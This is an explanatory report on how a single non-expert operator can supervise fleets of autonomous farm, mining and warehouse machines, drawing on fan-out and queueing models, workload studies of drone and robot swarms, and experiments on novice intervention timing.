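# How one non-expert operator can safely supervise a fleet of autonomous machines

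## The operator's job on farms, in mines and in warehouses

Autonomous tractors, mine trucks and warehouse robots drive themselves, but people still assign their work and deal with whatever they cannot handle. Increasingly, one person does this for many machines at once. This person, called the operator (or "controller" in mines), is responsible for supervising the fleet during a shift. Many operators are non-experts in that they have no training in robotics or in the fleet's software, though they may have worked on the same farm or in the same pit for thirty years. Whether they can do the job safely depends first on what the job involves, which differs a good deal between a field, a mine and a warehouse.

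### Supervising, assisting, driving and stopping

In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and handles exceptions while the machines do the moment-to-moment driving. For example, a driverless tractor might stop at a dark patch on the soil and send a picture to the farmer's phone. If the farmer sees that the patch is a shadow and taps a button to let the tractor continue, that is remote assistance, in which a person responds to a machine's request for help or suggests a route while the machine still drives itself. If the farmer instead watches the camera feed and steers the tractor around the patch with a joystick, that is teleoperation, which means driving a machine directly from a distance. Remote assistance needs only a brief judgement and can tolerate a slow connection, whereas teleoperation needs driving skill, unbroken attention and a video link that does not lag. While teleoperating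 one machine, the operator can do little for the rest of the fleet.

An emergency stop requires much less of the person using it. A bystander can halt a machine without knowing why it was moving, but somebody still has to work out afterwards what happened and whether the machine can continue.

One job can mix several of these. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes semi-autonomous bulldozers at Australian coal mines. The operator assigns a dozer to a slot of ground and drives the first push remotely. The dozer then repeats the push alone until it has finished the slot or made 12 passes, when the operator must reconnect. One person supervises up to four dozers. The operator needs a bulldozer driver's skill for the first push and, for the later passes, the habit of checking on a machine that appears to be fine.

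### Farms

*Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) follows Quint Pottinger of Kentucky through the 2026 planting season. Pottinger's day began at about 5:30 a.m. with a text message to wake a driverless tractor's onboard computer. By six Pottinger had checked the cameras and pressed go, and the tractor planted corn until around midnight. Pottinger planted the farm's 2,000 acres of row crops with a retrofit kit, a small tractor and an eight-row planter, and no company ran the operation for him. The combine still had a driver at harvest. The job is so new that Pottinger was the first farmer in the country to plant an entire crop this way.

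John Deere sells a tractor system that farmers can supervise by phone. AgriNews (2025) reported from a farm show in Illinois that the farmer maps the field beforehand, drives the tractor in, chooses how to till, adjusts the tool and leaves. The farmer then monitors and controls the work through a mobile app. Software plans the path and makes the turns, and 16 cameras on the cab roof cover the tractor and tool from every side. The farmer still makes the decisions that depend on the ground, such as whether the soil is dry enough to work and which field comes next.

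The farmer also still has chores. The Verge Today's *John deere autonomous farming ai machine vision kit* describes the system as it stood in 2022, when the farmer returned every eight hours to refuel the tractor and move it to the next field. When the software detected something unexpected, contractors in a kind of call center looked at the images first and alerted the farmer's phone only if the problem was real. Passing a decision from a machine to a person, or from one person to someone better placed to make it, is called escalation.

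Farmers can now buy more of this equipment than they could two years ago, mostly for simple jobs in open fields:

- John Deere (2025) announced its tillage kit in February 2025, with dealer availability that fall. It fits 9R and 9RX tractors from model year 2022 and 8R and 8RX tractors from mid-2020. John Deere (2026) then added a ripper and two large field cultivators to the tools that come ready for it.
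- Agco has a retrofit for tillage tractors. Mark (2026), in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*, describes it as a digital driver that plans and carries out a simple field task once the farmer has supplied a map.
- Sabanto added support for a further planter control system, Precision Planting's Gen 3 20|20, to its autonomous planting in November 2026, according to High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026).
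- Kubota and its partner Agtonomy were still running a pilot in October 2026 with a low tractor for orchards, as Martin (2026), in *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*, reported. Its intended jobs include spraying and mowing.

The fact that these products are on offer does not show that farms are using them. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists high prices, poor rural connectivity and farmers' scepticism as obstacles to adoption. Poor connectivity is a particular problem for a farmer who can see the tractor only through a phone.

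In *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Mann, Edet and colleagues compare four places from which a farmer could supervise an autonomous machine: the cab of another machine in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office, and somewhere off the farm. A farmer in the cab can respond fastest, but a breakdown stops both machines because the only person available has to leave the cab to deal with it. A farmer in the office can do other work but is far from the tractor. For large grain farms, the researchers favored the edge of the field, where the farmer can also haul supplies and make repairs.

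Mann and colleagues list seven things the interface must let the farmer do from any location: start the machine, read its instruments, see its key parts live, find it on a map, receive alerts, check what it plans to do next, and stop it or change the plan. The list does not include steering. It also leaves out refueling, repairs and walking out to a stuck tractor, which the same person usually does too on a small farm.

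### Mines

Large mines split that work among several people. The controller works shifts of twelve hours or more in a control room, sometimes on site and sometimes in a distant city. Fleet software sends each truck to an excavator and then to a dump, and reserves stretches of road so that no two trucks use the same stretch at once. Each truck stays in its lane and brakes for obstacles its sensors detect. The controller checks that the trucks are cycling as planned, reassigns them when an excavator breaks down, responds when a truck stops, and answers frequent radio calls and requests to enter the site.

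Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 people at a Western Australian mine about the jobs alongside the controller's. The builder maintains the digital map of lanes, intersections, dump areas and the zones where trucks must slow down. One builder said, "Without our role, the trucks don't run." The field crew, called pit technicians at that mine, clear rocks and other objects that have stopped a truck, recover trucks that have lost their network connection, and switch trucks to manual mode to drive them to the workshop. Excavator operators mark the spot where the next truck should stop and press a button when it is full. Bulldozers, graders and water carts still have drivers, who share the roads with the trucks.

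The builder's work is easy to underrate. In a 2019 article in the trade magazine *Engineering & Mining Journal*, Leonida relayed an example from the mining consultant Aidan Ayres. On Monday, trucks build a stockpile outward by tipping at its edge. On Tuesday, a crew digs the stockpile back past that edge, and on Wednesday the mine reopens it for dumping. If nobody surveys the new edge, a truck could drive off it, because the digital map still shows Monday's edge. For the same reason, mines usually update routes and boundaries every day. Leonida also notes that staffed vehicles in the driverless area carry emergency stops that can pause the fleet, so people other than the controller can halt it.

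Komatsu's *What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?* says that a truck running around the clock typically needs five drivers to cover every shift and the fly-in rosters, whereas one controller per shift supervises an entire driverless fleet. That may be accurate for the controller's position, but it leaves out the builder and the field crew, which makes the labor saving sound larger than it is. Controllers also report a harder job than this suggests. One quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues had about 25 trucks and one builder, and called the work "relentless". Others had expected automation to make their job easier but found the reverse, and some went six hours without a break because nobody could relieve them.

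Driverless haulage is well past the trial stage. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report 1,070 trucks worldwide in 2022, up 39% in a year, with 706 of them in Australia. They also cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. S&P Global (2023) reported nearly 1,600 by May 2023, including 975 in Australia. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but at that pace the 2025 forecast looks low.

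### Warehouses and yards

A warehouse shift has more interruptions and shorter distances. Typically, the fleet software decides which robot fetches which shelf or pallet and by what route, and each robot adjusts its own speed and stops for obstacles. The worker in charge of the floor starts the shift by checking that the aisles are clear and that enough robots have charged. The worker then handles exceptions, such as a dropped box, a robot that has lost its position or a damaged pallet that blocks an aisle, and decides whether to walk over, close part of the floor or call a technician. Pickers, packers and forklift drivers work nearby, and the robot vendor often has support staff available by phone. In a yard, where driverless trucks move trailers between parking bays and loading docks, there are also visiting drivers who have never seen the system.

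Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, so warehouses have far more robots than farms or mines. That total includes both robots that carry shelves in areas closed to people and robots that travel among workers, and the operator's job differs between the two. In a closed area, the operator's riskiest decision is when to let someone in. On a shared floor, people and robots meet all day, and safety depends heavily on whether everyone there can tell what a robot is about to do.

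### The safety case and the Jimblebar record

The main safety argument for automation is strong. Drivers of large vehicles get tired, lose concentration and get hurt, and a driverless truck has nobody in the cab to be injured. Mining companies report large gains. Rio Tinto found about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its staffed ones, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. BHP finished introducing driverless trucks at Jimblebar, its iron ore mine in Western Australia, in 2017, according to its *Celebrating 10 years of Jimblebar* (2023). BHP (2019) reported that heavy-vehicle safety incidents there fell by 80%, and a BHP executive quoted by AMSJ said the mine had 75% fewer collisions than the company's other mines.

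*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examines 998 truck incidents at a mine that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as Jimblebar. The mine's haul-truck incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years that spanned the change to driverless trucks. Of the 566 incidents with staffed trucks, 136 were injuries to drivers. Of the 432 with driverless trucks, three were injuries, all to technicians.

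The 90% figure is less reliable. Pascoe and colleagues give yearly rates for the site of 589 incidents per million truck hours in financial year 2014, then 858, 724, 540 and 51. Nearly all of the fall came in the last year, which fits the date the rollout was completed. But they also give an average of 921 for the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any single year, so the two calculations must have counted something differently. In their direct comparison, driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, only about a tenth fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers. They also found that the mine had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" rather than "safety" impact, so a search of the safety records alone would have missed them.

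Even taken at face value, the figure is a result for a whole mine, with its controllers, builders, field crew and procedures. It does not measure how well the controllers worked, how close they came to being overloaded, or what would have happened with fewer people around them, so a farmer cannot use it to predict the results of one person supervising machines by phone. People on foot and in smaller vehicles also remain exposed to the machines. After one driverless truck hit a shovel and another overturned at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile, the union there pointed out that its members still maintain roads in the area, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. BHP answered that it had trained more than 4,800 workers and had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material moves in the pit.

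When the trucks no longer had drivers, the most common hazard also changed, from a driver unaware of the situation to the condition of the road. The trucks that Pascoe and colleagues studied could not detect a wet surface, so a person had to notice the rain and slow the trucks down.

### Three kinds of expertise

Slowing the trucks for rain requires knowledge of the work, the robots and the interface. Somebody has to know that a particular ramp turns slick after a shower, and that the trucks will take it at full speed unless someone slows them. Somebody also has to know how to draw a speed zone on the screen and check that it has taken effect.

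At a mine, the three can be split among different people. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that the controller cannot see the road and relies on people in the pit to report its condition. They add that relations between the two groups suffer most when the controller has little field experience. Such a controller knows the interface better than the work. The opposite also happens. One mineworker told Pascoe et al. of spending a whole career judging by eye, without screens, before the driverless trucks came. Of the 25 people they interviewed, 24 said that their skills had changed.

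Like that mineworker, an experienced farmer starts out not knowing how the robots behave. Years on the same land teach a farmer where the wet spots are and what a badly set cultivator sounds like, but not which obstacles a camera system tends to miss, what a tractor does when its connection drops, or what a particular warning on the app means. Knowledge of the robots also goes out of date because the software keeps changing. At the mine that Pascoe et al. studied, upgrades came two or three times a year in the early period and changed procedures each time.

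Mines deal with this partly through formal training. Leonida reports that Rio Tinto, the state government and a public college in Western Australia created a Certificate IV qualification in autonomous control and remote operations. A farmer who buys a kit from a dealer has to be controller, builder and field crew at once. Mann and colleagues doubt that many farmers would pay a service company to take over some of this work, since farmers tend to prefer self-sufficiency and much of their field work cannot wait for a technician.

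## How many machines one person can supervise

A farmer with ten driverless tractors doesn't have to watch them all constantly, because each one works alone for a while before it needs help. When one does, the farmer deals with the problem and then turns to something else. Researchers call the number of machines one person can keep working this way the fan-out. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on it each time it needs attention.

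### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Suppose a tractor runs for 40 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. It takes up two minutes in every 42, or just under 5% of the operator's time. Fan-out (FO) is one divided by that share. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time:

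$$FO = \frac{1}{IT/(NT+IT)} = \frac{NT+IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each tractor runs alone for 40 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one operator can supervise 40/2 + 1 = 21 tractors. While one tractor runs, the operator has time to help the other 20.

Olsen and Goodrich mostly propose measures rather than test them, but they also explain why interaction time is likely to rise as the fleet grows. The operator has to choose which robot to help, work out what it was doing, decide what it should do next and enter the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots. Olsen and Goodrich thought the second was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. If a larger fleet raises the tractor's interaction time from two minutes to three, the formula gives 14 machines instead of 21.

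Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured both times directly. They had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Between turns with a robot, each student did arithmetic or guided a second robot, so the experimenters could control how long the first robot went without help. They then recorded how far its performance had fallen and how long the student took to restore it. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots that took instructions only for the next intersection were at or near zero.

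Neglect time depends on how well the operator needs the robot to perform. An operator who accepts slower work can leave a robot alone for longer, so the fan-out rises even though neither the robot nor the operator has improved. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, since robots in cluttered mazes needed help sooner. Crandall and colleagues warned that the measurements apply only to people with the same skills as those tested. A figure measured with a manufacturer's own test drivers may therefore be wrong for a farmer.

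They also gave the rule that, in a mixed fleet, each machine's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Ten tractors that each need two minutes of attention take 20 minutes in total. An eleventh machine that needs help every ten minutes would break the rule, even though the fleet's average neglect time would still seem long enough.

To test whether such measurements could predict real performance, researchers used data from 13 people to forecast how quickly 24 others would finish a search with three robots. The forecasts were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less capable robots, people finished faster than predicted because they spread the robots out and ignored any that had no target nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any target, so it would not help a farmer whose three tractors each have a separate field to finish.

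In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were moving on average. The simplest robots, which stopped at any obstacle, had a fan-out of 1.5. Robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles reached 5.1, or 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. Lowering the screen resolution, so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze, reduced the planning robots' fan-out from 5.1 to 4.0.

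The researchers first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, which gave times much longer than those in actual use. In practice, people stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set short, easy goals because they did not trust it to manage harder ones. Some paid volunteers also made little effort, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes, and fan-out went up. Operators may find the fan-out from a race hard to sustain over a working day.

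### Time spent waiting

The basic formula has no place for a machine that needs help while the operator is busy elsewhere, or for one whose problem nobody has noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT):

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each tractor waits two minutes on average before the operator starts to help it, the result drops from 21 to 40/(2 + 2) + 1 = 11.

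The researchers measured the waiting by having 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Everyone first had 90 to 120 minutes of training and had to pass a practice scenario. Interactions averaged 82 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realized that they needed attention. The researchers counted time as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the longest delays, on average, came when the operator was free to help.

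Such delays reflect a loss of situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next. They made up 63% of the recorded delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including all the waiting cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which software people used. The worst result came from software that showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. People became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected drones that needed attention at that moment.

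Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough. Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, so a figure measured with four drones cannot be used in the formula to calculate the result for twenty. Cummings and Mitchell present their version as a lower, more realistic upper limit, and say it does not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

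### Ten machines compared with 21

Queueing theory gives a way to calculate how long machines wait for help. In its standard model of one repairer and a fixed number of machines, each machine runs for a random time, then joins a queue until the repairer has dealt with it. The times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. Under this distribution, a machine that has been running for an hour is as likely to need help in the next minute as one that has been running for five minutes.

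Suppose there are N machines, and let pₙ be the share of time during which n of them need help, including the one the operator is helping. Over a long period, the number needing help must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back. There are N − n + 1 machines still running before the rise, and each stops on average once per neglect time. The operator clears one problem per interaction time. Setting the two rates equal gives:

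$$p_n = p_{n-1}\,(N-n+1)\,\frac{IT}{NT}$$

Since the shares must add up to one, this determines p₀, the share of time when no machine needs help. The operator is busy for the remaining share, B = 1 − p₀, and clears B/IT problems a minute. Each machine's full cycle of running, waiting and getting help therefore lasts N × IT/B minutes. Subtracting the running and the help leaves the average wait:

$$W = \frac{N \times IT}{B} - NT - IT$$

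With ten tractors, B is 0.462, so the operator is busy 46% of the time and the average wait is 20/0.462 − 42, or about 1.3 minutes. With 21 tractors, the operator is busy 87% of the time and the wait is about 6.4 minutes.

| Machines | Operator busy | Average wait | Machines running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 1.3 minutes | 9.2 |
| 15 | 67% | 2.8 minutes | 13.4 |
| 21 | 87% | 6.4 minutes | 17.4 |
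| 30 | 99% | 18.5 minutes | 19.8 |

Some requests wait much longer than the average. With ten machines, about one request in 65 waits more than ten minutes, and with 21, about one in four does. A tractor standing in an empty field can probably wait that long, but a haul truck blocking the only ramp out of a pit holds up everything behind it.

The formula gives 21 because it assumes that one tractor needs help every two minutes, just as the operator finishes with the previous one. The operator would then always be busy and no tractor would ever wait. In practice, three may stop within a minute of each other and then none for 15 minutes, and the operator cannot use the quiet period to help machines that have not stopped yet. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the number of tractors assigned to each operator has to be lower to allow for uneven demand.

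How much spare time an operator needs depends on how long a machine can safely wait and how busy a person can be without making mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In this example, supervising 15 machines would keep the operator just under that limit, and 16 would exceed it. Because the limit comes from studies of other tasks, a farm or mine should treat it as a warning sign rather than a target.

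Even these figures are optimistic. They are calculated for an operator who notices every request at once, has no other duties, and never slows down. They also treat stops as independent, although a rain shower or a network failure can stop many machines together. Finally, they depend on neglect time staying at 40 minutes. If bad conditions cut it to 20 minutes, the operator with ten machines goes from 46% busy to 79%, and the average wait rises to about 3.5 minutes.

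### One person and a hundred robots

In some experiments, one person has supervised a hundred or more robots, which may seem to conflict with these calculations. The best known took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET, a program on robot swarms run by the military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

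The robots were small drones and wheeled vehicles that searched a mock town for coded tags standing in for non-combatants, explosive devices and enemy fighters. One person, the swarm commander, directed them with a virtual reality headset from a building out of sight of most of the action. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked the same to the commander. The commander usually directed groups of robots using plans prepared beforehand. Robots found their own routes, and drones flew home by themselves when their batteries ran low.

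The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software turned these signals into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commander was overloaded in 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Overload happened often, but Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that it lasted only a few minutes at a time.

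The 3.2% figure is imprecise. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers filled in the visual part of the score with an average from a computer model, although the job was mostly visual. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced its bad readings with random values drawn from the good ones. The software that estimated workload was also trained on data from a different task. The results are reasonable evidence that the commanders were not overwhelmed for most of the exercise, but they don't show whether the true share was 3% or 10%.

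The more important limit is that the only two commanders had both helped to develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues say that commanders need training. A farmer new to the same headset would have none of that experience, and untrained operators may fail in different ways.

The commanders also had help from other team members, who acted as safety spotters, changed drone batteries and set up the software that passed commands to the robots. An experimenter relayed radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles: a commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander of that team did not give orders directly to the robots.

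It also mattered little if robots sat idle or were lost. The models used in the program cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and the scenario put many robots out of action early on. A ground robot that had finished its task stayed put until someone gave it another. Neglect time is very long when idle or disabled robots are acceptable, but a mine could not run 200-tonne trucks that way.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with pilots from the drone delivery company Wing. In one-hour simulations, pilots supervised either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones in flight while dealing with approaching aircraft and a change in the weather. Their overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the conditions. The report concludes that these results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots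 perform worse.

That conclusion goes too far. The pilots mostly watched a display of nearby crewed aircraft and, second to that, Wing's own interface, and they could pause all operations at once when conditions became unsafe. The drones handled their deliveries alone, so going from 30 drones to 100 added little work, as the researchers had predicted. In terms of the formula, each drone had a very long neglect time and needed almost no individual interaction. Also, only six pilots were in the condition with the most drones, too few to rule out a moderate effect. But the Wing evaluation does support the researchers' broader point that the number of machines alone is a poor guide to how hard the job is.

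When the machines need closer supervision, their number starts to matter in much smaller fleets. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. They could fly any drone by hand or change its route. The pilots kept track of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more than that they stopped following the mission as a whole and mostly reacted to alerts. Relying on alerts may be acceptable when they catch every serious problem, but it makes the operator less likely to notice one that the software has missed.

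### Ratios from working fleets

Figures from mines and robotaxis vary just as widely:

| Fleet | Machines per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Underground loaders at Northparkes, an Australian mine | Three best, four possible | Supervises loaders, typically filling each bucket by remote control |
| Semi-autonomous bulldozers at Australian coal mines | Up to four | Drives the first push in each slot and reconnects after at most 12 more |
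| Haul trucks, as one mine controller described them | About 25 | Reassigns trucks, responds to stops and answers the radio, with one builder |
| Haul trucks, according to Komatsu | A whole fleet | Supervises the fleet for one shift |
| Waymo robotaxis | About 43 (70 agents for 3,000 vehicles) | Answers questions from vehicles that keep driving themselves |

The table compares different kinds of work, so its tenfold difference between robotaxis and loaders doesn't mean that robotaxis are ten times easier to supervise. An operator who fills every bucket by remote control has to return to each loader on every trip, even when nothing has gone wrong. By the formula, a fan-out of four means that a loader runs alone for only three times as long as each interaction lasts. A robotaxi agent responds only when a vehicle requests help, and most of the fleet may need none for long periods.

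The figures also differ in which workers they include. Komatsu's leaves out the builder and the field crew, and the 70 robotaxi agents don't include the people who clean, charge and recover the vehicles. A farmer who supervises three tractors and also refuels and repairs them may do more work per machine than any of these operators.

Operators who share a fleet can also respond faster. Waymo's agents form a pool, so whoever is free can respond to a vehicle that needs help. In the queueing model, when one operator supervises ten tractors, each tractor that needs help waits an average of 77 seconds. When two operators share 20 tractors, the average wait falls to about 27 seconds, although the ratio is the same. A lone farmer has nobody to share the work with, so a ratio of machines to operators taken from a large pool would be too high for a farm.

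Finally, the numbers refer to different things. The crews at Northparkes distinguished between the number of loaders they could manage and the number that worked best. The controller with 25 trucks described an actual workload. Komatsu explained the staffing of a product it sells. None of these figures shows how many machines a person could supervise before safety declined, because nobody varied the number of machines and measured the effect on safety.

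### Workload over a whole shift

Most of the experiments were short. Cummings and Mitchell tested people in half-hour sessions, the Wing simulations lasted an hour, and OFFSET shifts lasted one to three and a half hours. But mine controllers work at least twelve hours, and Pottinger's planting days in Kentucky ran to about 18. A fleet that one person can comfortably supervise for an hour may be too large by the end of such a day.

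The OFFSET commanders' ratings suggest that someone can be tired even when the work at that moment doesn't seem very demanding. On two morning shifts of three hours or more, they rated their fatigue at about 52 out of 100 on average, but their workload at only about 37. The shifts alone may not have caused the fatigue, since the team worked at the site for an average of 13.5 hours a day, seven days a week, in a camp without heating.

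An operator's tiredness has a larger effect on a fleet than on a single machine, because a delay with one machine holds up the others waiting for help. If the operator with ten tractors slows from two minutes per interaction to three, the average wait rises from 1.3 minutes to 3.4.

Having too little to do is also a problem. An operator with only two of these tractors would be busy less than 10% of the time. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose situation awareness through boredom and complacency as well as overload. Supervising fewer machines is therefore not always safer. A farmer with two tractors may do better doing other work nearby, with a reliable alert, than watching a screen for twelve hours.

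In mines, controllers tend to do this other work on top of a full load. Chirgwin, a researcher who observed mine control rooms, found that they also had extra reporting tasks. In the queueing model, ten machines keep the operator busy 46% of the time. If reports and radio calls take up another 15 minutes of every hour, the operator is busy about 71% of the time with the same number of machines. That is above the level at which performance has dropped in other studies.

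Changes in fleet size during a shift can add to the operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked which color of drone had disappeared. When the number rose slightly from one clip to the next, people generally found the new number no harder, and sometimes easier, than if the previous clip had shown the same number. When it fell slightly, some of the earlier strain remained. After changes of eight or more, these effects on workload faded, but people made more mistakes after an increase. The clips lasted seven seconds and required no decisions, so the study is weak evidence about a twelve-hour shift, but it gives some reason to add machines a few at a time and not to assume that an operator recovers as soon as a few are removed.

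Mine controllers with nobody to relieve them have found that breaks are harder to arrange than one would expect from the ratios. Suppose the operator with ten tractors leaves for half an hour when all of them are running. On average, about five will have stopped by the time the operator returns, and more will stop while the operator works through the queue. Operators will therefore be tempted to work through their breaks. A fleet with one operator needs either a second person who can take over for half an hour or work that can safely stop for that long.

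## What untrained operators do differently

On a farm, the person who takes over for half an hour may be a relative or a seasonal worker who has never supervised a robot. Many of the experiments on fleet size tested pilots or people who had helped build the system, so they reveal little about how a beginner would do. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with more experienced people, but with only one robot.

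### Stepping in early

The researchers recruited 27 staff and doctoral students from their own institutions, Monash University and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems, on a screen showing a map, camera feeds and status information. Every mission included a point where the robot would fail, for example by getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. The participant could step in once per mission by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to.

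The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so each person saw the same events until placing a waypoint, which ended the simulation. They later ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnels the robot would have explored with that waypoint.

| Group | People | When they stepped in | Area the robot then explored | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, with little or no background in robotics or AI | 11 | Earliest | Not significantly more than the robot alone | 7.0 |
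| Intermediates, who knew some robotics or AI but not this simulator | 11 | Later | Significantly more than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later | Significantly more than the robot alone | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. People with more experience gave it more time to recover on its own. One intermediate operator waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself. In one mission, novices and intermediates directed the robot into a narrow tunnel, while the experienced group generally guided it away from the places where it failed.

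In another mission, the robot explored more when nobody helped. Its only serious mistake came near the end, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a shorter, unexplored one. Few participants noticed, and most had already used their one intervention on something less important.

The limit of one intervention probably makes stepping in early look worse than it would be at work, where an operator can correct a bad waypoint. But a fleet operator who steps in too soon still wastes time on machines that would have recovered alone, so machines that need help wait longer.

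The finding that novices' help made no significant difference is weaker than it sounds. Judging by the reported statistics, the researchers ran the robot alone only once on each map, so they compared 44 novice missions with only four unaided ones. They also seem to have treated each person's four missions as independent, although someone who is impatient in one is likely to be impatient in the others. This makes differences between the groups look more certain than they are. The overall difference in area explored was only just significant (p = 0.036) and might not remain so under a stricter analysis.

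The finding on timing is stronger, and it fits a 2013 experiment by Lewis and others, cited by Jiang and colleagues, in which novices gave stop commands more often than experts. But the timing finding still comes from a simulator and a small group of experts, and none of the novices was supervising work they had done for years. A farmer who knows where a field floods might choose better waypoints than these novices did, but would still have to learn how long the tractor usually takes to free itself.

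### Confidence without feedback

The novices were about as confident in their interventions as the experienced group, although the novices' help achieved less. The intermediate group was the least confident, perhaps because they knew enough to see what could go wrong. Only 19 of the 27 people, including seven novices, answered the question about confidence. Recalculating the test statistic from the published averages gives a smaller value than the one reported, but the difference between groups is still significant.

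The design of the experiment may have contributed to the overconfidence. Each mission ended with the waypoint, so participants never saw whether their help had worked. A farmer can usually see whether the tractor got moving again, but one who always steps in after five seconds never finds out whether it would have done so without help in ten.

A dealer therefore learns little by asking new customers whether they feel ready to supervise a fleet, and would learn more by watching them respond to a few recorded failures.

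Nearly everyone in the experiment was willing to help if the robot asked, and most preferred that to deciding for themselves when to step in. The preference seemed strongest among novices, but the difference between groups was not significant. A request would tell operators when to step in, which novices found hard to judge, but they would still have to choose a good waypoint. The robot also has to detect a problem before it can ask for help, and it probably wouldn't have asked before taking the wrong tunnel.

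### When a new command makes things worse

In the tunnel experiment, a robot often needed time to recover from a problem, and groups of robots may also need time to settle after a command. Researchers studying swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbors, have found that a second command given too soon can undo the progress made since the first. They call this neglect benevolence, because leaving the swarm alone for a while improves the result. The fan-out formula instead assumes that a machine's performance only gets worse the longer the operator neglects it.

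*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) studied simulated robots that each misread the direction they were given. To correct the errors, every robot repeatedly changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbors' headings.

Suppose three such robots stand in a row and the operator sends them north. The left one heads 40 degrees too far left, the middle one due north, and the right one 40 degrees too far right. They average their headings every two seconds. Each outer robot can see only the middle one, so its error halves each time, to 20 degrees after two seconds, 10 after four and 5 after six. If the operator sends a new heading after four seconds, the robots misread that one too, and the errors can jump back to 40 degrees. If this happened every four seconds, the outer robots' headings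 would always differ by at least 20 degrees. The robots would also drift apart, and a robot that loses sight of its neighbors can no longer correct itself.

A delay can also help when the robots' current movement is bringing them closer to where the next command needs them. Let T(t) be the total time the swarm takes to reach a new goal, including the wait, if the operator gives the command after t seconds. Waiting helps whenever

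$$T(t) < T(0) \quad \text{for some } t > 0$$

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that, in a class of linear systems, a swarm can perform better if the operator waits before giving a new command. It also gives a method for calculating the best moment. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) shows a simulated swarm that splits if it gets a new command immediately, and only four robots reach the goal. All of them reach it if the command comes later. In another example, in which robots change formation, the best time for the command is 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds is too early.

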